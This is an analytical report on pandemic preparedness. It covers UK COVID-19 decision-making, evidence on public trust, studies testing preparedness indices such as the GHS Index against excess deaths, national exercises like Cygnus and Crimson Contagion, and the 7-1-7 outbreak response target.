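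The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the early meetings because Britain assigned each type of emergency to a lead department. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found this model "fatally flawed" for a pandemic, since a health department can't direct the rest of the government. In its view, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, should have taken over as chair by 18 February instead of in early March.

By March, officials doubted that COBR alone could "bear the weight" of the response, but nobody had designed a structure to replace it, so the government had to create one as infections rose rapidly. On 16 March it set up four groups of ministers, for health care, public services, the economy and international matters, alongside a daily strategy meeting. The groups duplicated each other's work, and the hardest decisions still went back to Johnson. He later told the Inquiry that it should have been clearer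 which meetings were for discussion and which were for decisions.

Northern Ireland had a plan but struggled to staff it. More than 800 civil servants had trained to run its emergency arrangements in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. The government activated these arrangements on 16 March, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to run the hub, and it didn't open until 26 March. Infections that double every 3.5 days increase about sevenfold in ten days.

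Ministers had also not decided what they were trying to achieve. Scientific advisers can estimate how to keep infections below a given level only after someone has chosen that level. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lack of clearly stated objectives made the scientists' advice less useful, and none of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a strategy for leaving it. In November 2020, the head of the civil service was still asking for estimates of the wider harms of a second lockdown.

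Better committees would not have prevented every delay or weak measure. By autumn 2020 the UK government had a dedicated COVID-19 taskforce, but it imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, and England locked down again on 5 November. The Welsh cabinet made most of its decisions by consensus, which the Inquiry contrasts with the sidelining of the cabinet in London. But after receiving advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions, it waited until 23 October to start a two-week "firebreak". Ministers in both places knew by then how fast the virus could spread, and they seem to have delayed mostly because the measures were costly and unpopular.

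The Inquiry thinks an earlier short lockdown in England might have shortened the November one or made it unnecessary. This is open to doubt, because infections in Wales fell after its firebreak lockdown but soon rose again, and by December were among the highest in Britain. Scotland's quick local restrictions are better evidence for acting early, because they slowed the growth in cases that autumn without a nationwide lockdown.

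One of Hallett's recommendations in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) is that COBR should still handle the start of a pandemic, but governments should plan in advance how to move to a structure that can last. This seems sensible and cheap, though it would not make a reluctant prime minister decide faster.

### Whether trust saves lives

People who trust health advice have a reason to follow it, and an analysis of 177 countries linked trust to fewer infections. But trust might not be the cause of better results. Poverty or inequality might reduce trust and also force people into crowded homes and risky jobs. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* argues that economic inequality predicts worse outcomes within and between countries. A good response can also raise trust, but that can't explain the American results, because the researchers used trust levels from before the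 pandemic.

Results from elsewhere are less consistent. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that German states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but larger increases in the second and third. This may partly be because a state that starts with few deaths has more room for an increase. States that avoided infection early also had more people left to infect later. With only 16 states, a few unusual ones can change the result. Still, the study gives a reason not to judge the value of trust from one year of a pandemic.

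Experiments give better evidence of cause. About two years before Ebola reached Sierra Leone, researchers randomly chose some government clinics for one of two programmes. One brought staff and residents together to agree on improvements, and the other gave awards to the best clinics. Christensen, Dube and colleagues reported in 2021 that people then used these clinics more and were more satisfied with them. During the epidemic, the areas around them reported about 60% more Ebola cases than similar areas, and fewer patients died. The researchers concluded that the extra cases were probably due to sick people being more willing to come forward rather than to Ebola being more common.

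In the United States, doctors and nurses recorded short videos asking people not to travel for the 2020 winter holidays. Breza, Stanford and colleagues randomly chose which places would see them on Facebook. People in the counties that saw more of them travelled slightly less, and infections in the chosen areas were about 3.5% lower afterwards. The effect was small, but the videos cost little. Together, these experiments suggest that trust in health workers changes behaviour and can save lives, though probably fewer than the comparison of states would imply.

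### Raising trust, and losing it

The Sierra Leone trial shows that a government can raise trust in a local clinic by improving the service. Trust in a national government is harder to raise during a crisis, and very easy to lose. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had driven across England during lockdown. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, who were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England within days. They found no such fall in Scotland and Wales, where they asked people about their own governments.

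Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran experiments in Denmark and the United States in which people read different descriptions of a vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and didn't persuade people to accept the vaccine. A health ministry that expects to need the public's cooperation for years should probably be open about a vaccine's drawbacks, even if fewer people take it at first.

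The share of American adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to Perlis and colleagues. Confidence in scientists fell less. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, compared with 76% in October 2024. There is less evidence on trends outside the United States. A survey of 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 found fairly high trust in scientists, but it had no earlier round for comparison.

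The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body set up by WHO and the World Bank, also treats trust as something governments need to rebuild. Its *A World on the Edge* (2026) recommends independent monitoring of pandemic risks, fair access to vaccines and drugs, and steady funding. These may be good policies, but there is little direct evidence that they would make sceptical patients more willing to accept advice.

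Trust in a national agency also depends on who controls it. The share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for information on vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025, in polls by the health research group KFF. Most of the drop was among Democrats, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. People may distrust an agency because its advice has become worse, so more trust is not always better. In the same polls, people trusted their own doctors far more than any government agency, so a plan that relies on family doctors to pass on advice would be less affected by a change of government.

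## Preparedness scores and whether they predicted COVID-19 deaths

Most preparedness scores rely on plans, laws and laboratories because these are easier to check before a crisis than trust and good judgement. Governments and donors use the scores to decide where to spend money. COVID-19 gave researchers their first chance to compare the scores with deaths in a severe pandemic, and more than six years later they still disagree about the result.

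### Three ways to score a country

Under the International Health Regulations, every member state reports to WHO each year on its own capacities. Officials grade their country from 1 to 5 on 35 indicators in 15 areas, including surveillance, laboratories and border posts. A grade of 3 counts as 60%, and the overall score is the average of the 15 areas. These reports cover nearly every country, but governments may inflate their grades to look competent or lower them to attract aid.

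WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic. The evaluation is voluntary. A government first grades itself in 19 areas, then foreign experts visit for about a week to question officials, inspect some sites and agree final grades with their hosts. The purpose is to find gaps and plan how to fill them, according to Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. More than 100 countries have had an evaluation, and more than 60 have written a plan. Outsiders average the grades into a score out of 100 to compare countries, although WHO did not design the grades for this.

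The GHS Index scores 195 countries from public information, so it does not need their invitation. Its makers are the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Economist Impact, a research company whose analysts do the scoring. The 2019 edition had 140 questions, according to *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* by Rose, Paterra and colleagues, several of whom worked on the index. The answers feed into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure.

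### From a document to a score

A national plan for public health emergencies counts towards the response category of the GHS Index. An analyst searches government websites to check whether the government has published a plan that covers several epidemic diseases, whether officials have updated it in the past three years, and whether it provides for children or other vulnerable people.

Suppose a country satisfies half of the questions and so scores 50 out of 100 for its plan. If it also scores 0 for involving private companies in planning and 100 for having plans for measures such as school closures, it averages 50 for emergency planning. Emergency planning is one of seven indicators in the response category, which is one of six categories. Headley, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* that every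 part has equal weight in the 2021 edition.

A country that had no plan and then publishes a perfect one therefore gains 100 points on the plan itself, 33 on emergency planning, 4.8 on response and 0.8 overall. The gain is the same if nobody reads the plan, and a country that keeps a good plan confidential gains nothing. Public documents also rarely show whether anyone will turn up to carry out a plan, which was Northern Ireland's problem in March 2020.

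Equal weighting is itself a judgement, because it makes a country's record on trade and travel restrictions count as much as all of its emergency planning. Headley and colleagues note other criticisms, including that some indicators, such as those on biosecurity, may matter more to rich countries.

### High scores and high death counts

The first edition of the Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points and Britain second with 77.9, while Singapore was 24th with 58.7 and China 51st with 48.2, according to *Health system resilience and pandemic response*. The United States and Britain went on to have some of the highest death tolls among rich countries. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* adds that Vietnam, Uruguay, Ethiopia and Norway all ranked below the United States and fared better. Ethiopia is a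 doubtful example, because most deaths there go unregistered.

Several studies in 2020 compared many countries and found that those with higher preparedness scores had reported more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Two explanations are much more likely than preparedness having made the pandemic worse. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. These countries are also better at counting deaths.

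*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) later compared reported COVID-19 deaths with a model's estimate of all COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021. High-income countries had reported 74.6% of their estimated deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa had reported 8.8%. At those rates, if two countries had the same true death rate, the一 richer one's official rate would be more than eight times the poorer one's. Among countries with similar incomes, those with higher preparedness scores still had more complete figures. Studies that used official counts were therefore partly measuring how completely countries reported their deaths.

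### The study of 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues tried to remove both problems. They used estimates that include the deaths governments missed, produced by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Their data cover 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They analysed infections per person separately from the infection fatality rate, because distancing mostly affects how many people catch the virus, while hospitals affect how many of them die.

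The researchers first estimated what each country's infections and fatality rate would have been if the country had been average on factors its government could not quickly change. These factors included seasons, altitude, income and crowding for infections, and age, body weight, smoking and air pollution for the fatality rate. Age alone explained 47% of the variation in fatality rates between countries. They then compared the adjusted figures with 12 measures of preparedness, 7 of health-care capacity and 10 of social and political conditions. Finally, they checked whether trust and corruption were linked to vaccination and to how much people reduced their movements.

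None of the preparedness measures, including the GHS Index, the Joint External Evaluation and the separate parts of each, had a meaningful link with infections or the fatality rate. In 2021, WHO's oversight committee had also found no link for the Joint External Evaluation. Higher trust, however, was linked with fewer infections. If these links are causal, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark. For trust in other people, the figure is 40.3%, with a plausible range of 24 to 51%. Neither kind of trust had a clear link with the fatality rate, as one would expect if trust works by helping people avoid infection.

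That estimate depends on a large assumption, because inequality and corruption often accompany low trust and may do the harm themselves. The trust surveys also ran until 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

The finding of no link with preparedness also has weaknesses. Rich countries tend to have higher scores, so adjusting for income also removes part of any effect that preparedness had. Bollyky and colleagues used a strict significance threshold because they were testing many measures, which makes a weak link easy to miss. They concluded that a high ranking was neither sufficient nor necessary for success, citing Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low-scoring countries that did well. But Burundi, like most of sub-Saharan Africa, has too few records to count excess deaths directly, so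 the evidence for its success comes mainly from a model.

### Adjusting deaths for age

A year later, a different team reached the opposite conclusion. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared 183 countries using IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. To allow for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

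ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups of (reference death rate × population)

The reference death rates are those of the United States, so the denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if each of its age groups had died at the US rate. A ratio above 1 means that the country did worse than the United States after adjusting for age structure, and a ratio below 1 means that it did better.

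Take two hypothetical countries of 10 million people, with reference death rates of 0.05% under 65 and 1.5% over 65.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 9 million | 7.5 million |
| People over 65 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 4,500 | 3,750 |
| Expected deaths over 65 | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| All expected deaths | 19,500 | 41,250 |
| Excess deaths | 25,000 | 33,000 |
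| Ratio | 1.28 | 0.80 |

After accounting for age, Country A did worse than Country B. A lost 28% more people than the reference rates predict, while B lost a fifth fewer. B's crude rate is higher, at 330 excess deaths per 100,000 people against 250 in A, because B has two and a half times as many old people.

This adjustment reversed the link with the GHS Index. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and here a negative one means that higher scores went with fewer deaths. Before the adjustment, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was +0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the score accounts for about 15% of the differences between countries. The separate parts of the index varied a great deal:

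| Part of the GHS Index | Correlation with the ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| Biosecurity | −0.28 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

Government effectiveness, meaning how well officials make and carry out policies, predicted deaths much better than the full index did. It accounted for about 36% of the variation, even though it isn't specific to pandemics.

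Biosecurity means keeping dangerous germs safe from theft and misuse, for instance by locking laboratories and vetting their staff. It could hardly have protected anyone from a virus that arrived by air from abroad, but it predicted deaths slightly better than having an emergency plan did, probably because wealthy, well-run countries do both. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income, the links for biosecurity and for the plan both shrank to a size that chance could explain. The link for the overall score remained. Among countries with similar incomes, every five extra points went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

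The United States remained an exception. It had the highest score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio.

### Whose death estimates to believe

The result depends on whose estimates of deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess deaths from WHO and *The Economist*, they no longer found a clear link between preparedness scores and deaths. In the original analysis, the ratio was 0.21 lower for every five-point increase in score. It was 0.07 higher with the WHO estimates and 0.01 higher with those from *The Economist*, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

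The three sets of estimates disagree most where records are worst. For countries that score below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. In the example above, dividing Country A's excess deaths by 2.5 would cut its ratio from 1.28 to 0.51, and A would rank ahead of B.

Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two models rely too heavily on official COVID-19 counts, which are far too low in poor countries. A post-mortem study in Zambia provides some evidence for this, as it found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figure. But the same link between low scores and high mortality would also appear if IHME's model overestimates deaths in poor countries, and nobody can check whether it does because those deaths were never recorded.

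The age adjustment may also favour the index. Some evidence suggests that younger people made up a larger share of COVID-19 deaths outside rich countries. If the true death rate under 65 in Country A's part of the world were 0.15% instead of 0.05%, its expected deaths would rise to 28,500 and its ratio would fall from 1.28 to 0.88. Replacing the United States with any of 21 other reference countries barely changed the results, but those countries are all in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, so this test could not reveal the problem.

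Three of the eight authors worked for NTI, which co-owns the index, and two others worked at Brown University, whose staff also help to build it. The article declares no competing interests, which is a poor way to handle such obvious ties, though the team did publish the results that undercut its own conclusion. NTI was less careful, announcing in *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* that investments made before the pandemic had "saved lives". A correlation between countries cannot show this.

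Members of the team behind the 177-country study replied in a letter, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024), which, as its title suggests, objected to the treatment of income. The method of adjustment matters because a rise in income per person from $2,000 to $4,000 a year can transform a health system, while a rise from $60,000 to $62,000 changes little. A straight-line adjustment treats the two rises as equal, so it fails to remove much of the effect of poverty on deaths. A preparedness score that rises with income can then appear to lower deaths when the difference is due to income. Using the logarithm of income largely avoids this, because it treats every doubling as the same step.

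### Islands and other countries

*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises a December 2025 study that tried to address these criticisms. The study used the logarithm of income, adjusted for corruption, and took its scores from the 2019 edition of the index, which the pandemic could not have influenced. It also separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories. Many small islands have very low scores but kept the virus out by closing their borders, so grouping them with the others could hide a benefit of preparedness elsewhere.

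Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. Higher preparedness scores went with clearly lower mortality outside the islands, but had no link with deaths among them. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score 10 points higher predicts 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000.

That number applies only to a country that starts at 100 deaths per 100,000. The researchers analysed the cube root of mortality to keep a few countries with very high death rates from dominating the result, so the predicted benefit grows with the starting level. For a country starting at 300 deaths per 100,000, the same 10 points predict about 57 fewer. The model explains 48% of the differences in mortality between the non-island countries, but that figure includes the share explained by income and corruption.

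This is the best evidence for the index so far, and it comes from researchers who did not build the index. But their mortality figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so they don't settle the disagreement with WHO and *The Economist*. The finding on islands is also less clear-cut because Boyd and colleagues counted Britain as an island, although it scored very highly and did not close its borders in early 2020.

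The index may have discouraged the border restrictions that worked for islands. It gives more points to governments that did not restrict trade and travel in earlier outbreaks, in line with the International Health Regulations. Rose and colleagues found that each extra point on this indicator was associated with 0.77 more excess deaths per 100,000 in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic. Boyd and colleagues want future editions to measure border control instead. Baker was a leading advocate of New Zealand's elimination strategy, so he is not a neutral judge, but the gap between 59 and 193 deaths is large.

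In a later article, *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong*, Boyd (2026) argues that analysts should have been suspicious when the early results contradicted well-founded expectations. He is right about the early results, but researchers need to be just as suspicious of results they like. If they rework every surprising finding until they get the expected one, and then stop, the published studies will favour the index whether or not it predicts deaths.

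### Preparedness or general capacity

The most recent test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), used recorded deaths rather than modelled ones. It included only the 59 countries that had index scores and complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Across these countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little or no link from 2022 onwards.

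Jang and colleagues then split the countries into advanced and emerging economies. Within each group, the link between scores and excess deaths was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, and emerging economies had more excess deaths in the first two years. This difference between the groups would produce a negative correlation across all 59 countries even if a higher score made no difference between two advanced economies such as Denmark and Portugal. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

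The study covered only 59 countries, with fewer in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Complete records are also rare in poor countries, where a first laboratory or a first trained epidemiologist might make the most difference. The study therefore provides little evidence about the places where donors spend most of their preparedness money.

Headley and colleagues studied childhood vaccination in 191 countries instead of COVID-19 deaths. They first removed vaccination from the index so that the score would not include the outcome they were testing. In countries that scored at least 57 on the index, average coverage fell from 92.9% before the pandemic to about 92.5% in 2020 to 2022. In the others, it fell from 86.3% to about 83%. After adjusting for region and income group, they estimated that a high score had prevented a fall of 0.91 percentage points a year.

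The comparison is less convincing than the method suggests. Only 22 countries scored 57 or more, of which 19 were high-income and three upper-middle-income. The researchers also found the cut-off of 57 by trying one score after another until a protective effect appeared, which makes a chance result more likely. Still, vaccination coverage is a sensible measure, because governments have reported it in a standard way for decades and it shows whether ordinary care continued.

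Taken together, the studies make it likely that countries with higher preparedness scores had somewhat lower COVID-19 death rates in the first two years, after adjusting for the age of their populations and poor counting of deaths. It is still unclear how much of this came from pandemic preparations and how much from wealth and competent government. The early claim that preparation increased deaths was almost certainly based on a statistical mistake.

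### What one pandemic can test

Rose and colleagues compare the GHS Index to a fire inspection, in which an inspector can check that the alarms work but can't know whether people will leave the building when they ring. The comparison is fair, but it makes the index very hard to fault, because a high-scoring country's success can be credited to preparation and its failure blamed on leaders who didn't use what they had. To make the index testable, its makers would have to state before the next pandemic which indicators should reduce which harms, and by roughly how much.

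COVID-19 spread before symptoms appeared, killed mostly old people, and had an effective vaccine within a year. Indicators that hardly mattered in 2020 could matter a great deal in an outbreak of a different disease. Infection control in hospitals, for example, is far more important for a disease like Ebola. Similarly, a measure that predicted COVID-19 deaths may be useless for predicting deaths from another disease. Even a study of 183 countries covers only one virus. Neighbouring countries also shared variants, travellers and often policies, so their results were not independent.

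COVID-19 deaths could not have revealed the value of some preparations, such as laboratory safety. Good laboratory safety in 194 countries does not stop a pandemic that begins in the 195th, and when it prevents an outbreak, nobody sees the deaths it averted. The lack of a believable link between that part of the index and COVID-19 deaths is therefore not evidence of failure.

The scores are even less useful for predicting how countries would fare in an extreme pandemic. In 2021 they ranged from 16.0 to 75.9, so nobody has seen how a country with 90 points would fare. The estimate of 26.7 fewer deaths comes from COVID-19, which killed less than 1% of the people it infected, in countries where the power stayed on and most nurses came to work. Applying that estimate to a disease that kills 30% would be guesswork.

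A minister would do better to read a country's answers to the individual questions than to look at its rank. A missing plan for school closures or a laboratory that can't test for a common threat is worth fixing whether or not the total score predicts anything. Bollyky and colleagues found no link between the scores and deaths, but they agree that the tools are useful for finding such gaps. Many countries should start with death registration, which would show governments where people are dying during an outbreak and let researchers test the next set of scores against recorded deaths.

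## Exercises, reviews and response-time targets

A preparedness score can show that a country has a plan, but not whether people could carry it out. Governments can learn more by rehearsing an emergency or examining how they handled a real one.

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a scenario and officials explain what they would do. This is cheap, but a hospital manager can say that staff would isolate an infectious patient within ten minutes without having to show that they can. In a functional exercise, staff work from their real emergency centres and exchange real messages, but no patients or supplies move. A full-scale exercise adds ambulances, equipment and actors playing patients, so it can reveal practical problems, such as an isolation room filled with spare furniture.

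An after-action review follows a real event. The people involved compare their plans with what happened, look for the causes of any difference and agree on changes. Nobody can dismiss the event as unrealistic, but participants may remember it selectively or protect their employers. A single outbreak also strains only some parts of a system.

Resilience tests resemble regulators' stress tests for banks. Officials and clinicians choose a shock, such as a heatwave or a cyberattack, and trace its effects on staff, money and supplies to find where care would fail. The aim is to repair the system before a real shock, not to practise emergency roles. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Lessons from a global review of health system resilience* (2026) recommends such testing, but there is no agreed way to score the results. *How Is Health System Resilience Being Assessed?* (Tonga,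 Verdonck and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 reports and found three approaches: mapping a system's main functions, looking for the characteristics of resilience, and examining the strategies a system uses. None gives a full picture. Two teams could therefore test the same country, report different weaknesses and have no way to decide which mattered more.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain. They came from 13 government departments, the NHS, eight local emergency forums and six prisons, according to *Module 1 report*, the UK Inquiry's volume on preparedness (Hallett, 2024). The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's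 emergency committee. The scenario's death toll was realistic, since more than 220,000 British death certificates had mentioned COVID-19 by mid-2023.

The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and participants relied on memories of the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. The NHS proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of support to take them. Social care was still not ready when hospitals did this in March 2020.

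A committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017. It agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. The committee had asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but none of these ideas reached the board's work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

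By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the work on excess deaths, but had not finished the plans for expanding hospital and social care.

Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic planning. But an official had warned in August 2017 that the health department had too few staff for the programme, and the board missed its first deadline in early 2018. Hallett concluded that the work would have been late anyway. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. It also built up stocks of critical medicines. These benefits did not help care homes that lacked staff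 or tests.

### Planning for the wrong disease

Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Cygnus began in week seven of an influenza outbreak, so nobody practised stopping the virus. Eight months earlier, a smaller exercise called Alice covered the coronavirus MERS. Its scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people and whether to isolate people in hotels.

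Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan for increasing testing capacity, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials never completed the briefing or the quarantine plan. The association representing local councils, whose members would have had to support people in isolation, didn't learn about the exercise until 2022.

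Before 2020, the UK had practised containing a coronavirus outbreak of 50 cases and coping with a nationwide influenza outbreak, but it had never practised containing a virus on a national scale. No exercise in any of the four nations included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

The focus on influenza explains those omissions well, but it doesn't explain the lack of preparation in social care and hospital capacity, which matter in almost any pandemic. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after SARS, had already raised contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Officials had almost 17 years to act on that list, and ignoring these warnings probably did more harm than choosing the wrong virus. The warnings kept recurring, so officials could have recognised their importance at the time, although hindsight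 makes it easier to pick them out from the many recommendations in old reports.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States held a similar rehearsal months before COVID-19. The federal health department (HHS) ran two discussion exercises and a seminar, followed by a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

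In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of H7N9 bird flu home from China, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Reported COVID-19 deaths in the United States passed 586,000 in May 2021. The exercise started at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case. The same point in the COVID-19 pandemic was 7 March 2020, one day after the president signed the first emergency funding.

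| Finding in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give tasks to other departments | The White House put FEMA, the disaster agency, in charge of coordination in March |
| The federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law doesn't clearly cover pandemics | The president declared an emergency under that law on 13 March, which opened the fund |
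| HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies | Congress approved $8.3 billion, more than six weeks after the first known case |
| The country could not make or import enough masks, needles and drugs | Hospitals reused disposable masks, and states bid against each other for supplies |

During the exercise, HHS and FEMA kept information in separate computer systems and sent separate briefings to the White House. States didn't know how to request supplies or why officials refused some requests.

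Most of these findings applied to COVID-19 even though the scenario used influenza. The choice of influenza made the scenario easier in one respect, because existing antivirals worked against the virus and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose. The concern about the disaster fund proved less serious than expected, so an exercise can also identify obstacles that a president can remove if he or she chooses.

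HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. The government had very little time, since the final report is dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States. That was too late to build mask factories, but a few meetings would have been enough to agree on who would brief the White House. HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 only after a freedom of information request.

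### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's next large rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, corrected some of Cygnus's faults. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes it as a Tier 1 exercise, in which ministers take part and COBR meets. Its three main days, between 18 September and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and measures to limit the damage, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025).

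The imaginary disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some cause meningitis or paralysis. The choice was sensible because participants could not simply follow an influenza plan or repeat what they had done in 2020.

Much less is public about the results. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the report would follow in the winter. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March, draws on early findings and gives the same timing for the full report.

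That is slower than the Inquiry wanted. Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of each one and an action plan within six. The report was due in January 2026 if the three months ran from the last of the three main days, and by about the end of November even if they ran from the end of the summer recovery phase. Until it appears, outsiders can't judge whether the participants contained the virus, or whether social care coped any better than in Cygnus.

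### The 7-1-7 target

Large exercises are rare, but most countries have several real outbreaks every year. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives developed the 7-1-7 target, which uses these outbreaks as tests. It allows seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities, and seven days from notification for the early response, as the target's supporters explain in Global Health NOW (2026).

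The early response consists of seven actions. Officials have to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control, start protective measures such as vaccination, inform the public, and set up a body to coordinate the work. Response time is measured until all seven are under way or finished.

In 2025 health officials in Vanuatu applied the target to a whooping cough outbreak in Tafea province, as Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* describes.

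| Step | Target | Tafea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First case to detection | 7 days | 26 days |
| Detection to notification | 1 day | 1 day |
| Notification to completed early response | 7 days | 24 days |
| Total | 15 days | 51 days |

Tafea province lost 19 days before anyone recognised the outbreak and 17 days after officials knew about it. Its reporting line worked, so better telephones would not have saved time. If each patient infected two others and two weeks passed between one infection and the next, a 36-day delay would multiply the number of new infections about sixfold.

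The first multi-country results came from 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Bochner and colleagues found in 2023 that authorities detected 54% of these events within seven days, reported 71% within a day and completed the early response to 49% on time. Only 27% of the events met all three targets.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (August 2026) summarised studies of 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. No country met the target every time. Thai authorities notified 95% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases on time and responded to 99% on time, but did much worse with vaccine-preventable diseases and never met the full target for outbreaks in hotels. Zambia met the full target for 60% of cholera outbreaks but only 33% of those involving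 mpox or unfamiliar hazards, a worrying result for preparedness against a new pathogen.

Notification is usually the easiest step. Response failed slightly more often than detection in the 2023 study, but recent reports identify detection as the main problem. AFENET's *Strengthening outbreak detection and response in Tanzania* reports that authorities there notified 12 of 14 events on time and responded to 11 on time, and that detection was the main gap. In the five countries, the most widespread cause of delay was patients waiting before they sought care. Clinicians also fail to suspect the disease, which the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Enablers and barriers to 7-1-7 implementation and adoption in Uganda* lists as the top bottleneck in detection. Sewage testing could help with both problems, but most of these places would probably gain more from affordable clinics and better-trained nurses.

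The figures have several weaknesses. Thailand recorded 1,415 of the outbreaks, so any average across the five countries would mostly reflect Thailand. Undetected outbreaks never enter the records, and South Sudan's study covers only 18 outbreaks in more than 12 years. Better surveillance could lower a country's score at first, by finding old outbreaks that the country used to miss. Investigators also have to estimate the date of the first case afterwards.

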